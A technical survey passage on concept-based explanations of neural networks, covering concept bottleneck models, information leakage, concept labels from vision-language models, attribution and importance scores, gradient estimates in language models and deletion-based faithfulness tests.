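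In practice, classifiers trained on arbitrary concepts can be accurate. Schmalwasser and colleagues froze random projections and trained only the classifier on top. As they added random directions, its accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck, and models with meaningful concept lists of the same size did only slightly better. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues got over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes using random strings of letters as concepts, and again using terms from Roman law. One explanation based on the Roman law terms had "jurisprudentes" among its leading concepts.

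**Information leakage** occurs when the scores carry information about the class that the concepts' names don't account for. It can happen even when the scores detect the right concept. If fire engines usually get a "red" score of 0.9 and red cars get 0.7, both scores correctly indicate red, but the classifier can use the difference to tell the vehicles apart. Schmalwasser and colleagues found a projection that detected the concepts without error but had a leakage score of 0.56. A projection learned from unsuitable pictures had a leakage score of 0.41, so low leakage doesn't mean the names are right.

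### Attempts to limit leakage

Tapli and colleagues blame the two successive weighted sums, which are equivalent to a single weighted sum of the activation. They put a non-linear step into the projection so that the classifier can't simply undo it. With random strings as concepts, this lowered accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes by about 25 points, to about 60%. Guessing would give 1%, so a good deal of information still gets through.

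They also propose checking a vocabulary before training. A vision-language model scores every concept on a picture. They then convert the 100 highest scores into proportions and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. On the ImageNet classes, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for concepts from Roman law, out of a maximum of 4.61. The difference was much smaller for birds, at 4.31 and 4.49. This check measures whether the vocabulary suits the pictures, but it doesn't involve the network the concepts are supposed to explain.

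Srivastava and colleagues limit the number of concepts that each class can use. With an average of five per class, random directions reached 41% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73% for their own method, VLG-CBM. The limit is less effective on bird images, where random directions reached 69% with five concepts per class. The label-free concept bottleneck model, an established method that uses concepts written by a language model and scored by CLIP, reached 54%.

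Training with such a limit also differs from showing only the most important concepts of a larger model. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of the label-free model's predictions changed, as did 81% of the predictions from another method, LaBo. A list of the top five concepts therefore leaves out much of what determined these predictions. For VLG-CBM, which was trained with the limit, only 0.12% of predictions changed.

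### Concept directions from a different set of pictures

A direction for "striped" learned from fabrics may work poorly on animals, even though the word means the same thing in both cases. When the pictures change but the meaning of the concept doesn't, statisticians speak of covariate shift. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a theorem from the study of such shifts to bound the error of the concept scores on the task's pictures:

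$$J_{\text{task}} \;\le\; J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac12 d + S + B$$

$J_{\text{aux}}$ is the error on the auxiliary pictures used to find the direction, and $d$ measures how different the two sets of activations are. $S$ accounts for the limited number of pictures. $B$ is the lowest combined error that a single projection can achieve on both sets.

One can estimate $d$ by training a classifier to predict from a picture's activation which set the picture belongs to. If the classifier's error rate is $\epsilon$, then $d \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$. A classifier that does no better than chance has an error rate of 0.5, which gives $d = 0$. With an error rate of 0.05, $d$ is 1.8, which adds 0.9 to the bound. Since the average error of a score between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, the bound is almost uninformative when the two sets are easy to tell apart.

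The estimate of $d$ is more useful for ranking auxiliary datasets. In an experiment with artificial pictures, it correlated at over 0.9 with the actual error caused by changing the pictures. With bird photographs and Broden, a general collection of labelled pictures, the correlation was over 0.85. Computing the estimate requires no concept labels for the task, so it can be used where none exist.

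Schmalwasser and colleagues treat $B$ as negligible because the concept means the same thing in both sets, but this doesn't quite follow. People may apply one rule for "striped" to fabrics and animals while the network represents the two kinds of stripes by unrelated directions. No single direction would then suit both sets, and $B$ would be large even if $d$ were small.

### Concept labels from a vision-language model

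One can avoid the change of pictures by having a vision-language model label the task's own pictures. The labels will contain errors, but their effect depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their number. Write $\tilde c$ for the model's labels, $c$ for the true ones and $a$ for the activation. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a projection trained on $\tilde c$ is also the best projection for $c$ if

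$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c - c)\, a^{\mathsf T}\big] = 0$$

This assumes that the projection is a weighted sum with a standard output function and loss, and that training finds the optimum. The condition is called error orthogonality because it holds if errors in the labels are unrelated to every number in the activation. It also holds if the labels are perfect.

Suppose that 40 of 100 pictures show water, 10 of those also show a boat, and the labelling model applies the label "boat" whenever it detects water. If one number in the activation is 1 for water and 0 otherwise, all 30 wrong labels occur where that number is 1. The average product of the label error and that number is then 0.3 instead of zero, and training produces a "boat" detector that actually detects water.

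Random labeling mistakes do less harm, although they don't strictly meet the condition either. If a quarter of all labels flip at random, pictures with a boat have an average label of 0.75 and those without have 0.25. The errors are therefore negative on average for pictures with a boat and positive for the rest, so they are related to any number that tracks boats. But a projection fitted to these labels can still separate the two groups at 0.5, so it can give correct yes-or-no answers even though the condition isn't met.

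The labeling method can make concept labels depend on an image's class. VLG-CBM labels images with Grounding DINO, an object detector that finds objects described in text, but checks each image only for the concepts that a language model listed for its class. If "ladder" is on the list for fire engines but not for vans, a van with a ladder on its roof gets the label "no ladder", and the ladder concept then partly means "fire engine". *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) identifies this as a source of leakage.

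The amount of leakage seems to depend on the data. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), VLG-CBM largely avoided leakage on synthetic images of shapes, though it predicted the classes poorly. On CelebA, the face dataset, its measured leakage was 92%.

### What happens when the true concepts are known

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested both sources of error on Elements, the dataset of artificial pictures of shapes with known colours and textures. They trained a network on pictures with several objects, froze it, and used its activations to sort single objects into 36 classes, where chance accuracy is 2.8%.

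For each projection, they compared two classifiers. One learned to predict the class from the concept scores, as is usual. The other applied the true rule that connects concepts to classes, such as "red, striped and square" for the class of red striped squares. The second classifier can succeed only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy on the task | Learned classifier | True rule |
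|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task pictures, 25% of true labels flipped | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task pictures, CLIP labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task pictures, DINOv3 labels | 58% | 100% | 78% |
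| Task pictures, Grounding DINO labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier was almost perfect in every row. With concepts from visually different pictures, it got 100% while the true rule got 21%. With Grounding DINO's labels, it got 100% and the true rule got 4%. The classifier had learned to use the scores regardless of what they measured. Random label noise did almost no damage, as expected.

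Concept accuracy can also mislead. Grounding DINO's labels gave a fairly high accuracy of 85%, but the detector often missed concepts that were there. If each picture had 3 of 10 possible concepts, a projection that always answered "absent" would be 70% accurate but useless for telling the classes apart. In the second row, by contrast, only 70% of the yes-or-no answers were right, but the true rule still worked. Perhaps the scores ranked the concepts correctly and only the cut-off between "yes" and "no" was wrong.

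Two further measures in the study are hard to rely on. The first is the cosine similarity between each concept direction and a reference direction learned from true labels. It fell from 0.96 for pictures from the task to 0.47 for visually different ones, which looks reasonable. But it was only 0.02 for the projection trained on randomly flipped labels, even though its concepts were 98% accurate, and 0.05 for the one trained on CLIP's labels. Different training procedures can evidently produce very different directions that detect the same concept, so the similarity is informative only when both directions were learned with the same procedure.

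The second measure is the average correlation between label errors and activations, which Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest for choosing a labelling model. It was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, which makes Grounding DINO the best of the three. Ranking them by the true rule gives the reverse order.

Elements is also a harsh test for these models, which learned from natural images but had to label geometric shapes on a white background, so the 4% may not be typical of photographs. On bird photographs, Schmalwasser and colleagues again found that the errors of all three labelling models were related to the activations, but they didn't apply a true rule there, so the damage to the explanations is unknown.

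### Names for discovered concepts

Outside vocabularies can also supply names for concepts that an algorithm has already found. DN-CBM, a method by Rao and colleagues (2024), trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image activations. It then names each concept direction after the vocabulary word whose CLIP text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it.

This makes the discovery step independent of the words, but each direction is still given the nearest word, even if no word in the vocabulary fits. If the vocabulary contained only Roman law terms, a direction for wheels would be named with one of them. Srivastava and colleagues point out that CLIP's image and text embeddings are separated by a gap, even though they share one space, so similarity to a word is an imperfect measure of what a picture contains. Yuksekgonul and colleagues add that CLIP is less reliable for specialised terms,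 such as the "blue whitish veils" that dermatologists look for.

Vocabularies written by language models can include things that no picture shows, such as "loud music". *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that general, ready-made vocabularies gave accuracies two to three points higher on four networks. It attributes the difference to spurious and invented associations in the language models' lists. But random strings also perform well, so the higher accuracy is weak evidence that the names are better.

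*Concepts from Representations* (2026) argues that concept lists made without reference to the image encoder may include concepts that the encoder can hardly distinguish. Its method therefore starts by finding directions in the encoder's activations, then shows a multimodal language model the highest-scoring pictures for each direction and asks for a description. A language model rates the descriptions, and the method drops those with low ratings. The model is instructed to give high ratings only to concepts that are visible, help to tell the classes apart and don't describe the background. This filtering may produce a better classifier, but it is a poor way to find out what an existing network does. For example, if the network recognises fire engines by wet concrete, the method is likely to discard that concept because it describes the background.

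### Outside concepts without a new set of labels

Some recent methods keep the outside vocabulary but tie the explanation more closely to the original model. CLIP can classify pictures without task-specific training by comparing a picture's embedding $v$ with the text embedding $t$ of each class name. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, multiply both embeddings by a matrix $A$ whose columns are concept directions. The new score for a class is the sum of the products of matching concept scores:

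$$\langle vA,\; tA \rangle = \sum_j (vA)_j\, (tA)_j$$

EZPC's training keeps the columns of $A$ close to CLIP's text embeddings of the concept names, and the new class probabilities close to CLIP's own. Matching CLIP's probabilities fits the method to the original model, which training on labels does not do. On the 100 ImageNet classes, EZPC scored 68.2% and CLIP 69.3% on a measure that combines results on classes seen and unseen in training. The gap was wider on all 1,000 classes, where EZPC scored 48.1% and CLIP 53.0%.

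The two aims conflict. When Ozdemir and colleagues gave more weight to matching CLIP's probabilities, accuracy rose slightly, but concepts unrelated to the picture appeared in the explanations. A small example shows why this can happen. Let $v = (3, 1)$ and $t = (2, -1)$, ignoring that real embeddings have length 1. The original score is $v \cdot t = 5$. With the directions $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, the concepts contribute 2 and 3, which also sum to 5, as would the contributions from any other pair of perpendicular directions of length 1. Agreement with CLIP therefore can't determine what the concepts mean, which depends only on the pull towards the text embeddings.

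Ozdemir and colleagues call their explanations faithful by construction because the products add up to the score. This is true for EZPC's own predictions, but for CLIP's only where the two agree. Even there, the sum doesn't show that CLIP computes with these concepts.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the original network intact. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and GroundedSAM, a tool that locates whatever a phrase describes, outlines them in the images. ConEx keeps the attributes that occur often enough and whose outlines cover the object well. A concept's direction is the original network's average activation for the regions outlined for that concept, minus its average for regions that show other concepts. The language model and GroundedSAM supply only the names and outlines.

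To find a concept in a new picture, ConEx measures how well the activation at each location matches the direction. It combines this map with a standard heatmap of the locations that mattered for the class. It also blanks out the concept's region, runs the original network again and records the relative fall in the probability of the class:

$$w = \frac{p(x) - p(x \text{ without the concept})}{p(x)}$$

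If blanking out a region lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6, the weight is 0.25. This number comes from the original network, so no classifier can learn to compensate for a wrong name and hide the mistake. But blanking out a "yellow beak" removes its colour, shape and everything else in that region, so the weight doesn't show which of them mattered.

Elisha and colleagues check the directions by measuring how similar each one is to the activations of other regions that show the concept. They also measure its similarity to the gradient of the class's logit, which shows whether a small step along the direction would raise the logit. The first check can confirm a direction's name only if the outlines are right. If GroundedSAM consistently marked water as "boat", a water direction would pass the check under the name "boat".

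ConEx is also limited by its vocabulary. Kumar and Ahuja warn that any fixed list of concepts may miss important parts of a model's computation, and ConEx is especially likely to miss backgrounds because it requires concepts to cover the object. Elisha and colleagues suggest that such concepts may reduce the influence of accidental cues on explanations. But if a network relied on wet concrete, the explanation would list wheels and ladders, and the reader could tell that something was missing only from the low weights of these concepts.

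## Importance scores and what they approximate

We can only say that the concept "red" added 8 to a fire engine's logit by comparing that logit with an alternative, such as the logit without red or the logit from red alone. Each comparison has its own formula, and the formulas can give different scores even when the concepts are exactly the ones the network uses.

Most of the formulas use a function $\gamma(u)$, the logit that the head outputs for the activation rebuilt from the concept scores $u = (u_1, \dots, u_k)$. The baseline, $b = \gamma(0)$, is the logit when every concept score is zero. Because $\gamma$ is computed from the rebuilt activation, changing the formula cannot remove the fidelity error.

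### Scores for one picture

**Occlusion** sets one concept score to zero and measures how far the logit falls. **Insertion** starts from the baseline, adds one concept and measures how far the logit rises:

$$\text{occlusion}_i = \gamma(u) - \gamma(u_{-i}), \qquad \text{insertion}_i = \gamma(u_{+i}) - b$$

Here $u_{-i}$ is $u$ without concept $i$, and $u_{+i}$ contains only concept $i$. Occlusion measures how much the logit depends on the concept when the rest of the image is present, while insertion measures the concept's effect on the logit by itself.

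**Gradient times concept score** multiplies the slope of the logit at the picture by the concept score:

$$u_i\, \frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial u_i}(u)$$

This gives the same result as occlusion if the slope stays constant as the score falls to zero. It needs much less computation, because one backward pass through the head gives the slopes for all the concepts, while occlusion needs a separate run for each.

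**Integrated gradients** use the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the picture, so they take account of how the slope changes on the way:

$$u_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial u_i}(\alpha u)\, d\alpha$$

**Shapley values**, which come from game theory, average the difference a concept makes over every order in which one could add the concepts:

$$\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

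The sum runs over all sets $S$ of concepts that don't include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the logit when only the concepts in $S$ are present. Insertion is the bracketed term when $S$ is empty, and occlusion is the bracketed term when $S$ contains every concept except $i$. Integrated gradients and Shapley values always sum to $\gamma(u) - b$, while the other scores can sum to more or less than that.

The **total Sobol index** is a share of variance instead of an effect on the logit. One multiplies each concept score by a random number $m_i$, many times over, and records how the logit varies:

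$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(\gamma(u \odot m) \mid m_{\sim i}\big)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\big(\gamma(u \odot m)\big)}$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication, and $m_{\sim i}$ stands for all the multipliers except the $i$-th. The index is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if every multiplier except concept $i$'s were fixed. Fel and colleagues chose it for CRAFT because the gradients of large networks are noisy, and they get noisier as the chosen layer gets further from the output.

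### Two heads that most scores cannot tell apart

Suppose that a picture contains two concepts, each with a score of 1, and that the baseline is 0. One head multiplies the scores, so it needs both concepts. Another computes $\min(1, c_1 + c_2)$, so either concept is enough. Both heads give a logit of 1, and each concept gets these importance scores:

| Importance score | $c_1 \cdot c_2$ | $\min(1, c_1 + c_2)$ |
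|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 |
| Insertion | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times concept score | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total Sobol index (on/off multipliers) | 2/3 | 2/3 |

For the product, the slope along $c_1$ is $c_2$. This rises evenly from 0 to 1 along the path from the baseline, so the integrated gradient is 1/2. For the other head, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integrated gradient is also 1/2.

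The Sobol index in the table assumes that each multiplier is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The product is then 1 with probability 1/4, so its variance is 3/16. Switching the first multiplier on and off produces a variance of 1/4 when the second is 1 and no variance when the second is 0, for an average of 1/8. Dividing this by 3/16 gives an index of 2/3. The calculation for the other head is the same with the two cases exchanged.

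Occlusion misses concepts that can substitute for each other. If the second head also added a tenth of a third concept's score, occlusion would assign 0.1 to that concept and 0 to the other two, even though removing those two together would lower the logit by 1. Insertion instead misses concepts that affect the logit only in combination.

Gradient times concept score happens to match occlusion in both columns, but it can miss a concept's effect when the logit has levelled off. With the head $\min(1, c)$ and a concept score of 3, the slope is 0, so gradient times concept score is also 0, but removing the concept lowers the logit from 1 to 0.

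Integrated gradients and Shapley values give 1/2 in both columns, so they don't show whether the network needs both concepts or just one of them. A reader can't tell from this score what would happen if something covered the wheels. Using occlusion and insertion together would distinguish the two heads.

The Sobol index does not show the direction of an effect, and it distorts the effect's size. In the fire engine example, red contributes 8 and wheel contributes 1, so red accounts for 89% of the rebuilt logit. But variance grows with the square of the contribution, so red's index is 64/65, or 98%, and wheel's is 2%. Wheel's index would still be 2% if wheel had lowered the logit by 1 instead.

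Total Sobol indices count each interaction once for every concept involved, so the two in the table sum to 4/3. They also depend on how the multipliers are drawn. CRAFT draws them uniformly between 0 and 1 instead of switching concepts on and off, which gives indices of 0.57 for the product and 0.60 for the other head.

### Scores for a whole class

TCAV summarises a class by counting the pictures in which the slope along a concept direction $v$ is positive. With $h(x)$ for the activation, $g$ for the head and $X$ for the pictures of the class,

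$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X : \nabla g(h(x)) \cdot v > 0\}\big|}{|X|}$$

The TCAV score uses the original activations, so it has no fidelity error. But it doesn't depend on the size of the slope. In the fire engine example, the slope is 4 along "red" and 1 along "wheel" in every picture, and both concepts get a score of 1. A direction that has no effect on the logit gets 0, as does one that lowers it in every picture. The TCAV score doesn't use the concept scores either, so "wheel" can get a score of 1 for a class whose pictures contain no wheels.

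Averaging a local score such as occlusion over a class takes the size of each effect into account, but opposite effects can cancel. If a concept raises the logit by 5 in half the pictures and lowers it by 5 in the rest, its average effect is zero. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel and colleagues therefore record which concept is most important in each picture. A concept's prevalence is how often it comes first, and its reliability is the network's accuracy on the pictures where it does. For "lemon", the texture of the peel came first in 90% of pictures. A pile of round, yellow objects was much less reliable, as the network classified only 40% of the pictures where it came first correctly.

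ConceptSHAP applies the Shapley formula with $v(S)$ as the completeness score of a set of concepts $S$, so it divides up the accuracy that can be reached from the concept scores, rather than the logit of a single picture. In the earlier example, the network looks only at ladders, and in the data all red vehicles carry ladders and no others do. The colour and ladder concepts each give a completeness of 0.8 alone, and they also give 0.8 together. ConceptSHAP therefore assigns 0.4 to each, because the small network it trains can infer the ladder from the colour.

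Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models’ Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, measured a concept's impact by removing it (occlusion), both for single inputs and on average. They found that concepts from earlier methods, including ConceptSHAP, often had little impact, especially in the language models BERT and T5. They attribute this to concepts that merely correlate with the prediction. Redundancy is another possible cause, because occlusion also measures zero impact for a concept the network uses if a second concept can replace it.

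Their own method rewards concepts whose removal changes the prediction, whichever way it changes. This favours directions the head is sensitive to, though a penalty on reconstruction error discourages directions that don't help describe the activations.

Some of these numbers are estimates even for a single picture. With 25 concepts, an exact Shapley value would require the logits for more than 33 million sets of concepts, so researchers sample sets or orders. Sobol indices also come from random samples, and integrated gradients from a limited number of points on the line. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues used 32 sampling designs for Sobol indices and 30 points for integrated gradients. Occlusion, insertion and gradient times concept score need no sampling for a single picture, but their class-wide averages still depend on which pictures one includes.

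### When the scores agree

The disagreements in the table disappear when $\gamma$ is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant:

$$\gamma(u) = b + \sum_j w_j u_j$$

Removing concept $i$ takes away the term $w_i u_i$ and changes nothing else, so occlusion gives $w_i u_i$. Adding the concept to the baseline changes the logit from $b$ to $b + w_i u_i$, which is the same difference. The slope is $w_i$ everywhere, so gradient times concept score is also $w_i u_i$. Integrated gradients and Shapley values of the logit give the same result, because integrated gradients average a constant slope and Shapley values average identical differences.

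Kůr and colleagues point out that this case is common. K-means, non-negative matrix factorization and sparse autoencoders all rebuild activations as weighted sums. If the network is split just before the final layer, the logit is a weighted sum too. The weight $w_i$ is then the product of the final layer's weights and the concept direction, which is 4 for red and 1 for wheel in the fire engine example. The scores can differ again if one explains the probability instead of the logit, because the function that turns logits into probabilities is not affine.

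For the same case, Fel and colleagues prove in *A Holistic Approach* that occlusion, gradient times concept score, integrated gradients and RISE are optimal by three tests of faithfulness. RISE averages the logit over random masks that leave the concept in place. Two of the tests remove or add concepts in order of importance and track how the logit changes. The third correlates the total importance of randomly chosen concepts with the fall in the logit from removing them.

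In the deletion test, removing several concepts lowers an affine logit by the sum of their contributions, so removing the largest contribution first makes the logit fall fastest. Deleting red and then wheel takes the fire engine's rebuilt logit from 9 to 1 to 0, while the reverse order takes it from 9 to 8 to 0. In the correlation test, the four scores reach the maximum of 1.

Other gradient-based scores don't have this guarantee. The plain slope and SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over noisy copies of the concept scores, both equal $w_i$ regardless of how strongly the concept is present. In a picture with a red score of 0.1 and a wheel score of 1, they would rank red first, although red contributes 0.4 and wheel contributes 1. VarGrad, which uses the variance of the slope, is zero for every concept because the slope is constant.

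The optimality results hold only for logits and for concepts from the layer just before the final weighted sum. They also show less than they seem to, because the tests use the same arithmetic as the scores found to be optimal. The theorems hold even for concept sets that reconstruct the activation poorly or consist of meaningless directions.

For other heads, Kůr and colleagues bound the additivity error by how fast the gradient of $\gamma$ can change. Suppose that moving the concept scores by a distance $d$ never changes the gradient by more than $M d$. Then occlusion, insertion and gradient times concept score all satisfy

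$$\text{additivity error} \;\le\; M \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u \rVert^4}$$

where the average is over pictures. To prove this, they compare $\gamma$ with an affine approximation. Over a distance $d$, such an approximation is wrong by at most $\tfrac12 M d^2$. The whole logit therefore differs from its approximation by at most $\tfrac12 M \lVert u \rVert^2$. Each concept's importance score differs from the affine one by at most $\tfrac12 M u_i^2$, and these errors add up to at most another $\tfrac12 M \lVert u \rVert^2$. The total for one picture is $M \lVert u \rVert^2$, and taking the root mean square over pictures gives the bound.

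For the product head, $M$ is 1 and $\lVert u \rVert^2$ is 2, so the error can't exceed 2. The actual error is 1, since the importance scores sum to either 2 or 0, while the logit is 1. The bound doesn't apply to $\min(1, c_1 + c_2)$, because its slope jumps from 1 to 0.

The bound was of little practical use on ResNet-50 with a nonlinear decoder because, combined with the fidelity error, it was hundreds of times larger than the actual attribution error. With 50 concepts just before the final layer, the additivity error was 4.46 for occlusion and 2.40 for insertion, but only 0.09 for gradient times concept score.

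The last figure probably reflects the decoder's design. If a network consists of weighted sums and ReLU steps without added constants, doubling its inputs doubles its output, and gradient times input sums exactly to the output. The small error therefore isn't evidence that the individual scores predict the effect of removing a concept. A ReLU decoder's slope also jumps, so the theorem strictly doesn't apply to it, and Kůr and colleagues had to estimate $M$ by sampling.

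### Gradient estimates in language models

A sparse autoencoder for a language model can have tens of thousands of concepts, and removing each one separately would take as many runs. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients. If an edit changes the activation from $a$ to $a + \delta$ and the output is $F(a)$, the estimated change in output is $\delta \cdot \nabla F(a)$. When the edit removes a concept, this is gradient times concept score with a minus sign. When the edit swaps in values from another input, the technique is called attribution patching.

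*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* by Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compares such estimates with real interventions in four language models, on tasks such as recalling capitals and simple addition. They used the log-probability of the correct answer as the output. They left in place the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, so they measured effects in the original model.

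They also tested a prediction from a probe, which was a straight-line fit of the output to a concept's score at the last token. For small steps along a concept direction, the table gives the median ratio of the real effect to the gradient estimate. For concept removals that had any effect, it gives how often each method predicted the sign of that effect correctly.

| Model | Real effect ÷ gradient estimate, small steps | Right sign on removal: gradient | Right sign on removal: probe |
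|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.000 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.000 | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.001 | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 97% | 35% |

The near-perfect ratios are expected, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step. The results for removal are more informative, since the edit is as large as the concept score itself. But predicting the sign of an effect is easier than predicting its size. The probe did worse than chance partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. In three of the models, the probe predicted practically no change for about a third of the concepts chosen by one discovery method, although the gradient estimate was not negligible. Nearly all of these concepts were never active at the last token, which is the only token the probe uses.

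Larger steps make the estimates less accurate. When Guo and colleagues moved the activation by as much as a concept's highest observed score, the gradient gave the right sign for nearly all concepts. At five times that distance, the actual effect per unit differed from the estimate by more than half for most of them. This matters for steering, where researchers often use strong interventions, as *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) notes.

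Gradients were also better for choosing which concepts to edit. Guo and colleagues looked for the concept with the largest real effect at a step equal to its highest observed score. Ranking by gradient put that concept first in 16 of 28 cases. The discovery method, which relies on how concepts vary with the output, did so in 3, and the probe in 1. For the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the discovery method's top concept hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing its 23rd-ranked concept raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

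No amount of ordinary text would solve the problem for scores based only on activations and outputs. Suppose that every input produces an activation of the form $(x, x)$. A head that reads the first number and a head that reads the second both output $x$, so any statistic computed from these data is the same for both. But increasing the first number alone changes only the first head's output. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this for edits that move activations outside the range of variation in the data. The gradient differs between the heads because it depends on each head's own weights.

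Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study when gradient estimates fail. They write the error as

$$F(a + \delta) - F(a) - \delta \cdot \nabla F(a) = \tfrac12\, \delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how the gradient changes near $a$. If the output is the square of a concept score of 3, the gradient estimate is that removing the concept lowers the output by 18. The correction term is 9, which gives the true fall of 9. Zhang and Wang use the ratio of the correction to the estimate, 0.5 here, as a warning sign. They calculate this ratio for every component, at about three times the cost of an ordinary backward pass, and apply the correction only where the ratio is high.

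On models of up to 9 billion parameters, most of the error came from the layers after the edited component rather than the component itself. A correction based only on the component's own curvature was worse than no correction, with errors above 750%. For large edits, a version that divides the edit into smaller steps works better, and it reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. These tests used attention heads and neurons. Zhang and Wang note that a sparse autoencoder's encoder adds its own curvature, which they did not measure.

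Encoder thresholds are one source of error in gradient estimates. Many autoencoders set a concept score to zero unless it passes a cutoff, so an edit at one layer can switch on a concept at a later layer. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* points out that attribution graphs, which map how concepts influence one another, usually include only the concepts that were active before the edit. A gradient estimate for those concepts can't include the effect of the newly active concept.

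Accuracy also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. The π0.5 result is a reason to check gradient estimates on each new model, although neither result involves sparse autoencoder concepts.

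The results for such concepts were more favourable in an image model. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), editing the concepts with the highest attribution scores changed a target concept by 7.70 on average, against 0.23 for randomly chosen active concepts and 0.01 for those with the lowest scores. The edits to the top concepts were about four times as large as those to the random concepts, which accounts for some of the gap, but their effect relative to the size of the edit was still about ten times as large.

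### Whether one score is correct

One way to choose a score is to list the properties it should have and look for a formula that satisfies them. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) proposes three properties. The contributions of separate examples should add up, splitting an example into two identical ones with the same total probability should not change the score, and the score should be high when the concept and the prediction tend to occur together.

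Many formulas satisfy the three axioms. Suppose a network labels 20 of 100 pictures "fire engine", all 20 are red, and 20 other pictures are also red. If 1 stands for yes and −1 for no, the average of "red" over the predicted fire engines is 1, so redness appears necessary for the prediction. The average prediction over the red pictures is 0, so redness is far from sufficient. The average product of the two over all the pictures is 0.6. All three averages are valid importance scores.

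Feng and colleagues link TCAV to necessity and the completeness score to sufficiency. Their TCAV result concerns the average slope rather than the share of positive slopes, and it needs a strong assumption. It guarantees agreement within 0.1 only if the network predicts the class solely for activations within about 3 degrees of a single direction. Their own measures involve no intervention, so two concepts that always occur together get equal scores even if the network uses only one of them.

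Shapley values have a stronger justification because they are the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares sum to the total, interchangeable concepts get equal shares, a concept that never makes a difference gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two functions are the sums of the shares for each. But they are unique only for a given $v(S)$, the value assigned to a set of concepts $S$. Using the logit for $v(S)$ produces different scores from using completeness, as ConceptSHAP does.

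The theorem also treats concepts only as present or absent. Integrated gradients satisfy similar conditions for scores that vary continuously, and they can disagree with Shapley values. With the head $c_1^2 c_2$ and both concept scores at 1, the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, while integrated gradients give 2/3 to the first concept and 1/3 to the second. The square doesn't affect the Shapley values because they use only scores of 0 and 1, which squaring leaves unchanged.

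Even when $\gamma$ is affine and these rules agree, the importance score depends on the baseline. Suppose the average fire engine has a red score of 1.5. Red contributes $4 \times 2 = 8$ to the example's logit when measured from zero, but $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ when measured from the average fire engine. The first number is relevant to why the network favours "fire engine" at all, and the second to why this picture's logit is higher than that of a typical fire engine.

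## How faithfulness is tested

A deletion test removes concepts from a picture or its activation, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records how far the network's output falls after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall steeply at the start. An insertion test begins with no concepts and adds them in the same order, so a good ranking should make the output rise steeply.

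Deleting red first took the fire engine's rebuilt logit from 9 to 1 to 0, and deleting wheel first took it from 9 to 8 to 0. The area under the curve turns each result into a single number. If the horizontal axis shows the share of concepts removed and straight lines join the points, the two areas are

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{9+1}{2} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1+0}{2} = 2.75 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{9+8}{2} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{8+0}{2} = 6.25$$

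A better ranking has a smaller area under the accuracy curve. Bhusal and colleagues instead use the area above the curve, so in their results a larger area is better.

### Deleting pixels, weights or concept scores

Kumar and Ahuja sorted the existing deletion tests by what they edit. Several edit the pixels. ACE's test paints the concept's region grey, MCD's inpaints it to match the surroundings, and HU-MCD's masks it. CDISCO finds concepts with a matrix factorization closely related to PCA, and its test sets the network weights associated with a concept to zero. CRAFT's test sets the concept score to zero, rebuilds the activation and passes it through the network's head.

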